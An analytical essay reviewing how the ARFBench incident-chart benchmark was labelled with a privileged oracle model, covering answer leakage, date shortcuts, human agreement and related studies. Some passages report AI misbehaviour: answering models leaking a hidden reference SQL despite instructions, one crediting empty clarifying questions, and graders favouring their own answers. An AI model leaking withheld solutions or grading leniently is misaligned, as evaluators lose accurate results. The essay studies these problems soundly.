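The researchers themselves reviewed and corrected the putative labels for the remaining questions in Label Studio, an open-source program for labelling data. Abou-Amal and colleagues write that the team manually checked every question for correctness and privacy and threw out the unsuitable ones. This is more thorough than the system Barton describes for Datadog's incident-investigating agent, which flags a generated label for human review only if its confidence score is below a threshold.

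The reviewers checked the answers against the incident reports, which can catch cases where the oracle misread the thread or missed a later correction. But they could also have confirmed a true label that could not be worked out from the chart. Neither account of the review describes reviewers trying to answer from the chart alone, or writing down their own answer before seeing the oracle's. The description of people changing putative answers suggests that they could see those answers as they reviewed, and so may have been anchored by them.

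Two terms in the paper could make the review sound broader than it was. Xie and colleagues write that they checked for leakage, but they mean leakage of sensitive data and don't mention checking for leaked answers. In a table comparing ARFBench with nine other benchmarks, they also call it "expert-annotated", which by their definition means that experts wrote the primary evidence about the series, in this case the messages in the thread. The term doesn't mean that experts independently labelled the 750 questions.

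After the review, the pipeline cut each longer list of choices to five by keeping the correct answer and drawing four others at random. The draw can't have been completely random, because "No Anomaly" always remains as an option. The cut can change how hard a question is, though it doesn't make a correct label wrong. The printed magnitude example offers 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 25, 100, 125 and 625, and the correct answer is 25. A candidate has to read the chart fairly carefully if 10 and 100 remain, but a rough glance is enough if the nearest remaining numbers are 1 and 625.

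### The added pairs of unrelated series

Engineers tend to post charts they think are related, so two series from the same incident are often correlated. If all the paired questions used such series, a candidate could do well by usually answering that the anomalies were related. Xie and colleagues therefore added pairs of series from different incidents and labelled them as unrelated. These negative pairs also make the test more realistic, since an engineer or AI agent investigating an incident will see many irrelevant charts.

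The label is nearly automatic, because two series from separate incidents are usually unrelated. Two incidents on the same day could share a cause, though, and the 63 incidents were resolved over 24 days, an average of more than two a day. The researchers write that they determined the added pairs to be unrelated, but they don't explain whether they checked each pair or relied on the incidents being different.

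The dates on the charts might reveal which pairs are the added negatives. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, and Xie and colleagues do not report testing it. The filter is meant to remove any pair from the same incident whose time ranges do not overlap. The negative pairs were added after the pipeline had run, with no mention of requiring their dates to overlap. If the filter worked, a question about two series from different days almost certainly uses an added pair, so its anomalies are labelled unrelated in the answer key, whatever the lines look like.

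Candidates would easily spot this. For paired questions, they receive one image with both series on a shared time axis and a separate image of each series. If the dates are far apart, the two lines occupy different parts of the shared axis. For a leading or lagging indicator question, this rules out three of the five choices (that the first anomaly leads, that it lags, and that the two are perfectly correlated), leaving only "not correlated" and "no anomaly in one or both". For a correlation question, it rules out just one choice, but a candidate that knows most charts contain anomalies can guess that the two series have unrelated anomalies.

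One of the paper's examples looks like one of these added pairs, judging by its dates, although Xie and colleagues do not identify it as one. The question asks whether a series of build failures correlates with a series of indexing errors, and the correct answer is that both contain anomalies but are not correlated. The model developed for the paper answered correctly and gave the dates of the spikes as 20 and 25 March, but it got some other details wrong. Xie and colleagues also explain the answer by noting that the series are from different days.

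Using the dates is more legitimate than reading the answer from a caption, because two anomalies five days apart usually are unrelated, and an engineer would draw the same conclusion. But the question is supposed to test whether a candidate can compare the shapes and timing of two anomalies, and here the candidate only needs to read the time axis. Removing the charts would not reveal this shortcut, because that would also remove the dates. A better test would be to score a simple rule that uses only the two time ranges and answers "not correlated" whenever they do not overlap.

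The builders could instead have used only pairs with overlapping dates. Those questions would be harder, but their labels would be less certain, because incidents that happen at the same time are more likely to share a cause. Someone would have to check each pair against both threads. Most of that checking is unnecessary for pairs from different days.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 333 paired questions are added pairs, but Xie and colleagues do not give the number. They used the same pipeline to make a separate set of training questions from incidents in early April 2025. Adding negative pairs increased that set from 207 questions to 395, so the added pairs made up almost half of it. The share in the benchmark may differ.

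### What the documentation leaves out

Xie and colleagues do not report a score for the privileged baseline they describe, and Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* has no entry for it. The leaderboard's "Model-Expert Oracle" is the imaginary judge mentioned earlier, not the model that wrote the labels.

Scores for each category would be especially useful here. If the thread greatly improved a model's answers about correlation but made little difference to its answers about start times, reviewers could concentrate on the correlation questions and try to answer them without the thread.

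The paper also does not name the oracle. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorted the series into subject areas such as networking and databases, but that was a separate task. The candidates include four models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google. Without the oracle's name, readers can't tell whether the oracle or a closely related model is among the candidates and benefits from shared errors.

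Xie and colleagues also do not report how many putative labels the reviewers changed. That number would roughly indicate how often the oracle was wrong. But if reviewers changed only 2% of the labels, the oracle might have been very accurate, or the reviewers might have been too ready to accept its answers. A breakdown by category would help more, particularly if it separated false labels from questions that reviewers discarded because the chart did not contain the answer.

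The README that Xie and colleagues published with their code has instructions for installing the software and running models on the finished benchmark, but none for generating, filtering or reviewing the questions.

It is also unclear whether any labels changed between versions of the benchmark. An abstract by Xie and colleagues for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives GPT-5 a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 51.9% in the later paper. Both versions have 750 questions from the same number of incidents and series. Corrected labels could explain the difference, but so could a change in scoring or variation between runs of the model. A dated list of label changes would show whether they contributed.

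## What ARFBench's own tests say about its labels

Xie and colleagues ran two models with parts of the input missing and had four people answer a quarter of the questions, mainly to compare models with one another and with people. They never tested the labels directly, but these results give indirect evidence on whether the labels are correct and whether the charts contain the answers.

### Scores without the charts

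The two models were GPT-5 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In one run they received everything except the charts, and in another everything except the captions. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Frequent-choice baseline | 45.1 | 84.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o, no chart | 35.2 | 82.9 | 22.9 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
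| GPT-4o, no caption | 49.3 | 79.3 | 47.7 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o, full input | 47.2 | 79.3 | 49.0 | 34.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5, no chart | 32.9 | 82.9 | 21.6 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5, no caption | 56.3 | 80.2 | 49.7 | 54.4 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5, full input | 62.7 | 82.0 | 55.9 | 62.5 | 51.9 |

Datadog's leaderboard also lists "GPT-5 (text)" at 56.4%, from a different test in which the model received the measurements as numbers instead of a picture.

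Without the charts, GPT-5 answered 247 of the 750 questions correctly (32.9%): 92 of 111 in Tier I, 66 of 306 in Tier II and 89 of 333 in Tier III. More than a third of its correct answers came from Tier I, where the answer is nearly always the same. On the other 639 questions, which all have five choices, it got 155 right, while random guessing would get about 128.

This is good evidence against large leaks through the captions. If the captions had given away the answers to 200 of those 639 questions, GPT-5 could have scored about 288 by guessing the rest. Its actual score is consistent with about 34 leaked answers, or 5%, but a slight preference for common answers would explain it without any leak. Nearly all of the score above guessing comes from Tier III, where one answer is correct in almost half the questions.

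The test could have missed some leaks. Without a chart, a model may pick "No Anomaly" or give no usable answer, and then it loses marks even where the text contains a hint. GPT-4o got 17 more questions right than GPT-5 without the charts, although it does much worse than GPT-5 with them, so the score probably depends partly on how a model guesses.

GPT-5 also couldn't exploit patterns in the answer key the way the frequent-choice baseline does. There could be subtler patterns, such as where the correct number tends to fall among the five options. A model trained on questions from the same pipeline might learn them.

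Xie and colleagues have such a model, Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental, which joins Datadog's time-series model Toto to an open-source vision-language model. They trained it on 395 questions from the pipeline, along with synthetic ones. With full input, it has the highest accuracy in the paper, 63.9%. Running it without the charts would have been a stricter test for leaks, but they don't report doing so.

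Even that run would miss leaks that depend on the charts, such as the date shortcut described earlier.

### Why accuracy misleads on presence questions

GPT-5 did slightly better on presence questions without the charts (92 right) than with them (91). Judged by accuracy, the charts were useless.

Macro-F1, however, rises from 53.9% without the charts to 66.9% with them. If 94 of the 111 correct answers are "yes", only a few combinations of answers would produce these scores. Without the charts, GPT-5 seems to have answered "no" six times and been right twice. With them, it answered "no" 19 times, correctly identifying eight of the 17 normal series but also calling 11 anomalous series normal. It had started to tell the two apart, but its extra mistakes on anomalous series cancelled out the gain in accuracy.

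Always answering "yes" gets 84.7% accuracy here but only 45.9% macro-F1. Of all the models in the paper, only Claude Opus 4.6 beat that accuracy, with 88.3%.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because 17 questions determine half of the presence score. One more correct "no" from GPT-5 would have raised its macro-F1 by about two points and its accuracy by less than one. In the other categories, where the choices are times or numbers, Xie and colleagues sort the answers into classes such as "smallest" or "late" and compute F1 across the classes. The overall figure is consistent with an average over the eight categories, weighted by their number of questions. Macro-F1 uses the same answer key as accuracy, so it doesn't protect against false labels.

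### Scores without the captions

Without the captions, GPT-5 answered about 48 fewer questions correctly, including 27 fewer of the paired questions in Tier III. The captions alone revealed little about the answers, so they seem to have helped GPT-5 interpret the charts. This makes sense for paired questions, because a candidate that knows what two series measure can better judge whether one would affect the other. But captions containing hints that are only useful alongside the charts would produce the same result, and neither test can rule that out.

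GPT-4o's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 47.2% to 49.3% without the captions, entirely because of the paired questions. Its macro-F1 fell slightly, so it probably gained mostly on common answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that models differ in how well they use the additional context. The GPT-5 result matters more for the labels because it shows that at least one candidate could use the captions to recover some of the oracle model's information about the systems.

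### Four people answer 188 questions

The participants were four time-series researchers at Datadog, two of whom were experts in monitoring software systems ("domain experts" in the paper). Xie and colleagues drew 188 questions at random, a quarter of the benchmark, and kept the mix of categories the same. Each participant first had to score at least 90% on 16 practice questions from the training data. This probably cleared up misunderstandings about the task, but it may also have favoured people who tend to agree with the answer key.

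The two domain experts scored 72.7% on average and the two non-experts 69.7%. The difference is five or six questions, which means little with so few people, and the non-experts scored slightly higher on the paired questions.

The paper compares people's scores on 188 questions with the models' scores on all 750, and by that comparison the best model is 8.8 points behind the domain experts. The 188 questions were apparently easier than the rest. GPT-5 missed 58 of them and Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental missed 59, for scores of 69.1% and 68.6%, which are about level with the non-experts and roughly four points behind the experts.

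The study is the paper's most reassuring evidence about the labels. The participants gave the key's answer about 70% of the time without seeing the incident thread, so a large share of the labels must be recoverable from what candidates see. This evidence would be somewhat weaker if any of the four participants had also helped review the labels, and Xie and colleagues don't say whether any had.

The remaining 30% is a mixture of human mistakes, false labels and unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues attribute some of the experts' errors to a tedious task and an interface without interactive charts.

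### What the agreement figures measure

Xie and colleagues also calculated how often the participants agreed with each other, using two statistics that correct for luck. Cohen's kappa compares two people:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two people give the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Suppose two people each answer "yes" to 85% of yes-or-no questions. By chance, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.9 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, because most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

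Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the answers were pooled and reassigned at random. It also works with more than two people and with missing answers. For two people who answer everything, it is usually close to kappa, as it was here.

Across the six possible pairs of participants, kappa ranged from 0.627 to 0.711 and alpha from 0.626 to 0.715. By the usual conventions, these kappa values indicate substantial agreement, and 0.667 is the minimum alpha for tentative conclusions. Only the pair of non-experts had an alpha below that. Expertise did not increase agreement, since the second domain expert agreed more with each of the non-experts (0.700 and 0.711) than with the other expert (0.667).

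These numbers describe people who answered from the charts. The people who made the labels had a different task, because they could see the incident thread and the oracle's proposed answer. Measuring their reliability would take two reviewers labelling the same questions separately, as Tran and colleagues arranged for their cloud incidents. The ARFBench paper reports no agreement figure of this kind. Agreement among participants can't replace it, since participants could agree on an answer that the thread contradicts, and reviewers could have agreed perfectly on labels that nobody could reach from the charts.

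A kappa of 0.667 means the two domain experts gave the same answer to at least 126 of the 188 questions, or 67%, and they matched the key 72.7% of the time. The key is therefore about like another competent participant's answers, but a key drawn from privileged information ought to be better.

### The 23 questions both experts missed

Xie and colleagues looked for unanswerable questions by checking whether people and models had missed largely the same ones, which might have been too hard or impossible. On 23 of the 188 questions, both domain experts were wrong. GPT-5 got 11 of these right and Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental got eight. At least one expert was right on 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed. Xie and colleagues take these results as evidence against unanswerable questions and against a ceiling at the experts' level.

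Random guessing among five choices would match the key on about five of the 23 questions, so GPT-5's 11 matches are unlikely to be pure luck. At least one of the experts or GPT-5 matched the key on 176 of the 188 questions, which leaves 12 that all three missed. That number would be higher if the sample contained many questions where nothing narrows down the five choices, but about 23 such questions, an eighth of the sample, would be enough to produce all 12.

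The argument is much weaker for questions where the chart rules out some wrong choices but not all of them. In a hypothetical benchmark of 188 questions, the chart is enough to answer 92, and every expert and model gets those right. On the other 96, the chart leaves two choices open, so each expert and model has to guess between them at random.

| | Imagined benchmark | ARFBench sample |
|---|---|---|
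| Average score of the two experts | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-5's score | 74% | 69% |
| Questions both experts missed | 24 | 23 |
| Share of those that GPT-5 got right | 50% | 48% |
| Share of GPT-5's misses that an expert got right | 75% | 79% |

Half of the imagined questions are unanswerable, and the errors look almost exactly like the real ones. Hard but answerable questions would give the same figures if each reader got them right half the time. People who guess separately also make different mistakes, so the pattern of errors can't show whether half of ARFBench's questions are unanswerable or only hard.

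GPT-5's 11 successes could instead mean that it shares some of the oracle's errors. If the oracle misread a chart and the reviewers kept the label, two experts who read the chart correctly would both be marked wrong, and the question would be one of the 23. GPT-5 would be marked right if it misread the chart in the same way. If 5% of the labels were false, the sample would contain about nine of them, and perhaps six would be in this group. False labels should therefore be concentrated among the questions that seem to show a model outdoing the experts.

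This is worth checking because the two experts often agreed on an answer that differs from the key. Together they gave about 273 correct answers, and at least one was right on 165 questions, so both were right on about 108. They gave the same answer at least 126 times, so they must have agreed with each other on roughly 18 or more of the 23 questions where neither matched the key. If they had picked wrong choices at random, they would have agreed on about six. They may have been misled by the same feature of the chart, or followed a reasonable reading that the thread contradicts, or they may have been right and the key wrong.

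One of the 23, the question about build failures and indexing errors on different days, clearly supports Xie and colleagues. Its label hardly depends on the oracle, and both models answered correctly while the two experts gave different wrong answers. Another published case, which is less clear, asks whether rising use of a queue came before or after a change in the number of running copies of a service. Gemini 3 Pro compared a drop in the copies from 09:30 with the queue filling up at around 11:30, and answered that the queue lagged. According to Xie and colleagues, the queue led, because its earlier rise had caused the system to start more copies. They agree that the model read the graph correctly and attribute its error to a lack of domain knowledge. But the answer depends on which change counts as the anomaly, and that choice may have come from the thread.

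ARFBench's wider error analysis can't show whether its labels are correct, because it had no category for a false label or an unanswerable question. ARFBench sampled 50 model errors and classified 48% as misperception, 42% as failure to use the available context and 10% as failure to follow instructions, so every disagreement with the key counted as the model's fault.

Because the paper doesn't name the oracle, the scores are only weak evidence of which models might share its errors. GPT-4.1 got just 47.9% overall but 68.4% on magnitude questions, the best score of any model, while both pairs of people got 60.5% on their sample. A model close to the oracle might do well on these questions, since their labels come mostly from the chart. But GPT-4.1 leads GPT-5 by only two magnitude questions, and it got just 33.9% on start times, which also depend on the chart. Having someone check the 23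 questions against the system's logs would reveal much more.

### A perfect choice between two answers

The "model-expert oracle", the imaginary judge described earlier, has the highest score on the leaderboard, 87.2%. Xie and colleagues paired a domain expert's answers with a model's, and at least one of the two matched the answer key on 164 of the 188 questions. The paper names the model as Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental in one section and GPT-5 in another.

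The study gives no evidence that a model is a better partner for an expert than a colleague would be. At least one of the two experts was right on 165 questions, so a perfect choice between their answers would score 87.8%, slightly more than the pairing of an expert with a model. The paper calls the result of that pairing a "superhuman frontier", and Abou-Amal and colleagues present it as a sign that experts and models complement each other, but having two answers to choose from raises the score whoever gives them.

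The score also can't be used to estimate how many questions are answerable, because a second attempt adds lucky guesses. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 84, two perfect chart readers would guess separately on the 20 thread-only questions, and a perfect judge of their answers would score about 87. Most of the difficulty for a real judge would be knowing which of two conflicting answers was correct.

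### Different versions and newer models

GPT-5's macro-F1 is 53.2% in the ICLR 2026 workshop abstract by Xie and colleagues and 51.9% in the full paper. This gap is unremarkable, since the paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 47.2% to 55.4%. The authors' hybrid model dropped by more than 4.3 points, from the highest macro-F1 of all models in the abstract to fourth place in the paper, with 48.9%. The abstract also reports a 7.1-point improvement for the hybrid without naming the comparison. Retraining, corrected labels or a change in scoring could explain the drop. Datadog asks users of the leaderboard to cite the workshop version, although the leaderboard's scores match the later paper.

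The April 2026 leaderboard has no models newer than those in the paper, the most recent of which are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. But Xie and colleagues released their evaluation code and data, so others can test newer models. Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues (2026) did so in *TimeRLM*, using the 306 Tier II questions. GPT-5.5 scored 59.5% from the charts, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5 in the original paper. With TimeRLM, a method that lets a model examine the measurements by writing and running code, GPT-5.5 scored 61.4%. They also reran Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental and got 52.0%, which is 3.6 points below its score in the original paper. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 from the charts is also 3.6 points, so it may partly reflect differences in set-up.

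They trained a small model, with four billion parameters, to use this method on synthetic series in which a computer had placed the anomalies, so the training labels did not come from ARFBench's oracle. On questions about which channels are anomalous, its accuracy rose from 31.6% to 65.8%, twice GPT-5's accuracy from the charts. Many of those answers must therefore be present in the measurements, and GPT-5's low score probably reflects difficulty reading crowded charts more than bad labels. However, the category has only 38 questions, and the small model's accuracy on start times fell from 30.4% to 26.8% after the same training.

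## Experiments that give a model the extra information

Xie and colleagues did not measure what the incident thread contributed to ARFBench's labels. The simplest test would be to run the same task with and without the thread. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for AutoBencher in 2024.

### AutoBencher with and without Wikipedia

GPT-4 Turbo wrote AutoBencher's questions. For subjects such as history and economics, it proposed a topic, retrieved relevant Wikipedia articles, and wrote questions and answers from them. The models being tested had to answer without the articles. GPT-4 Turbo also received their scores on earlier topics so that it could propose harder ones.

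To see what the articles contributed, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without them. The median candidate scored 95% on these questions, and the best candidate made no errors. The best candidate's error rate, which the researchers used as their measure of difficulty, was 32% on questions written with the articles. When a model writes questions from memory, similar models can apparently answer them from memory too.

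Candidates also miss questions that have false labels or that nobody could answer, so a harder benchmark isn't always a better one. Li and colleagues checked for false labels by showing crowdworkers each question with its proposed answer and a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had picked from the article, and asking whether the answer was correct. If the paragraph wasn't enough to decide, a second round of raters got the whole article. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics questions. About 5% of the answers were wrong, from roughly 3% in mathematics and economics to roughly 7% in history and science. The researchers put the usual error rate of human-made datasets at 1–5%.

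False labels therefore account for only about three of the 32 misses per 100 economics questions. The other 29 could reflect real gaps in knowledge or bad questions, and the human check can't separate the two because the raters always had the source text. The check tested AutoBencher's requirement that the source text support the answer, but not its requirement that candidates be able to answer without that text.

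One published question asks for "a byproduct" of Ford's large wage increase, and the keyed answer is that it gave workers the means to become customers. A rater with the article would approve this answer, but the higher wages also reduced staff turnover. A candidate that answered with reduced turnover would probably be marked wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo graded each response by comparing it with the key. The search for hard topics could favour vague questions like this one, because they lower candidates' scores.

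### What later generators check

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) is a free program that turns any set of documents into a benchmark. Several models write questions from each passage and must support every answer with exact quotations. The program compares the quotations with the passage letter by letter and drops a question if the average match is 0.85 or lower, where 1 is a perfect match. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation that doesn't support the answer would pass. The program also merges questions that are nearly the same.

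Twenty trained annotators then rated 2,000 of the questions, with three ratings per question. By majority vote, about 85% were clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. The share was highest, at 96%, for questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. These figures aren't comparable with AutoBencher's 5% error rate, because the annotators could reject a question for being unclear even if its answer was right.

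"Answerable" also means something different here, because the annotators checked whether the passage contained the answer. That is the right check if candidates also receive the passage. If they have to answer from memory, it is the same check that AutoBencher's raters made, and it doesn't test whether the questions can be answered without the passage.

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) comes closer to testing it. A model scored each question's clarity without the source text, then scored the answer's correctness with it. Many of the human-written questions used for comparison made sense only next to the original passage, so a model rewrote them. For example, it changed "What day was the game played on?" to name Super Bowl 50 and the stadium. Rewriting fixes unclear questions, but a clear question can still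 ask for something that only the passage reveals. The scoring model, Llama 4 Maverick, also wrote some of the questions, so it sometimes graded its own work.

Both groups also report that their benchmarks rank models much as human-written ones do. YourBench produced new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the ranking of eight models stayed the same. Majurski and Matuszek found a rank correlation of 0.91 with human-written questions. These results are useful for anyone who only wants to know which model is better, but they are weak evidence that the labels are correct, because errors that affect all models alike don't change the ranking.

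### Graders that can see the solution

Zhou and colleagues gave privileged information to models that grade answers. In most of their experiments, two models answered the same prompt, and a third, with or without that information, decided which response was better.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such comparisons with known human preferences, the extra information was advice on how to judge responses to each type of prompt, rather than the solution to each prompt. With this advice, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%, and that of the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%. For ordinary chat and safety prompts, Gemini Pro wrote the advice itself after seeing 20 rated responses of each type. If those examples came from the test set, they may have revealed a little about the right answers. But the largest gains were on difficult chat prompts, for which the researchers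 wrote the advice by hand, and Flash's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.2%.

Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, is closer to ARFBench because each question has a reference answer. About five people rated each pair of responses, and the researchers measured how well a grader's ratings correlated with the average human rating. Gemini Pro's correlation was 0.28 without extra information, 0.35 with a caption of the image, 0.57 with the reference answer, and 0.64 with the caption, the reference answer and a short guideline. With the extra information, Gemini Pro and Flash agreed with the human average better than individual human graders did.

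That comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. They graded every pair eight times, which evens out random variation. The human raters had also seen the reference answers, so part of the agreement may come from using the same source. A wrong reference answer could mislead the people and the model in the same way, and the correlation would stay high. The experiment shows that a model can apply a reference answer much as people do, but it does not test whether the answer is right. An oracle model that reads an incident thread must also find the answer among guesses that the engineers later dropped.

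Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader on Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and its correlation with expert graders rose by 0.37, to 0.71, when it had the full solution. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached a correlation of 0.60, so most of the benefit of having the solution probably came from the final answer.

Privileged information did not remove every bias. Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of Gemini Pro's errors on Vibe-Eval would fit a simple preference:

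| Preference | Without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| For the longer response | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| For its own response | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| For formatted text | 20.0% | 9.1% |

They conclude that the extra information had no effect on the preference for its own responses, and that fair grading may require a different model. However, the percentages are shares of the errors that remained, and better graders make fewer errors. The smallest totals that would produce all six percentages are 30 errors without the extra information and 11 with it. With those totals, self-favouring errors would have fallen from 13 to 5. The totals could be larger, but the share alone can't show that the number of self-favouring errors stayed the same.

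It is also unclear how much of the 43.3% was favouritism. Gemini Pro had written one of the two responses in each pair. If the two models were equally good and the grader never called a tie, about half of its errors would favour its own response by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of self-preference didn't separate favouritism from quality, so a model that correctly preferred its own better answers could look biased.

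### Hints that candidates are meant to see

The same solutions can also make hard problems easier for candidates. Answer leakage has this effect by accident, but here the help is deliberate and its amount is known.

Zhou and colleagues took mathematics problems that Gemini Pro and Flash almost never solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each human-written solution into three hints, each a partial solution that included the one before, and was instructed not to reveal the final answer. The candidates, models from 2024, solved almost none of the problems without hints and about 80% with all three. Two candidates that looked equally bad without hints differed clearly after one or two hints, but were hard to tell apart again after the third.

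The hints changed what the test measured, because finishing a solution is a different skill from finding one. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as the Gemini models, but it gained less from hints, and with enough of them Gemini Flash was more than 30 percentage points ahead. A benchmark should therefore report scores with and without hints separately.

Incident questions could use hints too. Suppose candidates have to say which of the shop's services failed first. They could get the chart alone, then the fact that cart sends requests to checkout, and finally the fact that engineers had just released a new version of checkout. If capable candidates keep failing until they get the last hint, the question may depend on information found only in the thread. A person would still have to check, since that hint might just make a difficult chart easier to read.

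### A model that answers questions with the solution in view

A model that replies in free text has much more room to reveal information than the oracle in ARFBench, where the answer choices are short. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a model reveals.

They studied unclear database requests. For example, "list the top earners" leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. One model asks clarifying questions, a second plays the user and answers them, and a third writes a database query in the language SQL. A program then runs the query to check whether it does what the user wanted. The paper calls the model that plays the user an "oracle", but this section calls it the "answering model" because it doesn't label anything.

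A perfect answering model would reveal only what a real user would. The paper defines leakage as the extra success that comes from falling short of this:

leakage = success rate with the actual answering model − success rate with a perfect one

Since nobody has a perfect answering model, the researchers replaced the answering model's replies with those of a program that returns a stored reply for each unclear point. They kept the questioning model the same and used the resulting drop in success to estimate how much the original replies gave away. In a tougher test, a script asked about every unclear point and requested as much detail as possible, including "the exact SQL".

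They also tested whether the answering model gave credit for questions that deserved none, using a script that asked only "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." On at least two of six datasets, one answering model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, credited these questions with raising every unclear point.

Finally, they compared leakage when the answering model could and couldn't read the reference solution. The table gives the change in leakage, in percentage points, when the model could read the solution. Parentheses mark results whose 95% interval includes zero.

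| Dataset | Normal questions, Qwen3-14B | Normal questions, Gemma 3 27B | Requests for the SQL, Qwen3-14B | Requests for the SQL, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | (3.2) | 7.1 | (0.5) | (1.3) |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | 2.9 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | (0.8) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| AmbiTab-TACO | (−0.2) | (1.1) | (−0.4) | (−0.2) |

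Access to the solution raised leakage by up to 10.4 points. Leakage also rose in several cases where the questioning model had not tried to extract the solution. There was no detectable change on the TACO dataset, but it has only 187 requests and the intervals for normal questions extend about three points either way, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

The answering model's prompt included an instruction not to reveal any part of the reference SQL and a promise of a $10,000 bonus for doing well. This is good evidence that withholding the solution is safer than asking a model to keep it secret. ARFBench takes the safer approach with its captions.

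The leaks also make success rates misleading. Questioning models succeeded more often with Gemma than with Qwen on all six datasets, including AmbiQT, where the rates were 69.3% and 57.7%. But when the questioning model was given an unrelated request on AmbiQT, so that its questions were mostly irrelevant, Gemma still credited it with raising 70.9% of the unclear points, compared with 9.9% for Qwen. Someone who looked only at success rates might choose Gemma as the better stand-in for a user.

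### Do models do better on benchmarks they wrote?

Using an oracle model to build a benchmark can also give that model or related ones an advantage. Yuan and colleagues measured this advantage in seven models that each wrote their own tests. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-made benchmark.

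To find out why models did better on their own tests, the researchers changed one ingredient at a time. In mathematics, using human-written questions that the model had only reworded raised its ratio by 0.021. Using the model's own questions, with new wording and labels from o3-mini, raised it by 0.025. Using human-written questions with the model's own labels raised it by 0.092. The researchers therefore attribute 67% of the advantage to wrong labels. This is only a rough estimate, because the three effects add up to 0.137, more than the total advantage of 0.103, so they must overlap. In the second test, the labels treated as correct also came from o3-mini rather than from human annotators.

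The seven models worked without reference documents. Privileged context should reduce the largest part of the advantage if it makes the labels more accurate. ARFBench's question templates should limit the other two parts, because the oracle chooses neither the topics nor the wording of the questions. The experiment tested neither prediction.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to remove the advantage by having several models pool their lists of topics and reword each other's questions. The model that wrote a question also receives the other models' answers and reasons, and can correct the question's label. The program then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose scores agree better with the combined result. The advantage fell almost to zero, and the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

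This works best when the models make different mistakes. If most of them share a wrong answer, their answers may lead the one correct model to change its label, and the weighting will favour the tests that contain the shared error.

In the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, models had an advantage on their own texts even though wrong labels played no part. When an independent program scored the translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on the others' texts. When the models also did the scoring, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. But Gemini showed no advantage on its own test in Kurdish, one of the four languages.

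Repetition explains some of this. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Models also wrote easier texts when they also had to supply a translation, presumably because they avoided sentences they couldn't translate. Choosing more varied texts reduced the advantage but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues recommend writing tests in languages the model knows well, and they consider the method reliable when strong models test much weaker ones.

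Other results show no favouritism. In the AutoBencher experiments, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written. When Li and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions instead, the GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order. *PADMÉ* (2026) tested models that judge the work of AI agents. One judge was 9.1 points more accurate on work by its own model than on other work, another was 0.6 points less accurate, and a third was 15.7 points less accurate. These gaps mostly followed how hard each agent's work was for all 25 judges to assess, so they are weak evidence of bias in either direction.

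The evidence therefore doesn't support a fixed correction for the scores of models related to the oracle. Benchmark builders can avoid much of the problem by naming the oracle and reporting related models' scores separately. Using two unrelated oracles would be better still, because readers could then see whether the ranking changes with the answer key.

### Published privileged baselines

Ghoroghchian and colleagues report the results closest to a full privileged baseline. On AmbiTab-Bird, the model that writes the queries succeeded 26.3% of the time when given only the unclear request. Its success rate rose to 66.7% when another model could ask clarifying questions, and to 86.2% when it received the answers to all the unclear points. They note that HiL-Bench, another benchmark from 2026, also tests agents both without the missing information and with all of it.

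Comparing the three scores shows where the failures come from. Better clarifying questions could raise the success rate on AmbiTab-Bird by up to 19.5 points, but the remaining 13.8% of requests fail even when the model has all the missing information. Some of those may be too hard for the model, and others may have a faulty reference solution. On AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact, the success rate stayed close to 10% whatever the model learned about the request, because the model had trouble writing complicated queries. The score from clarifying questions alone would not have shown that cause.

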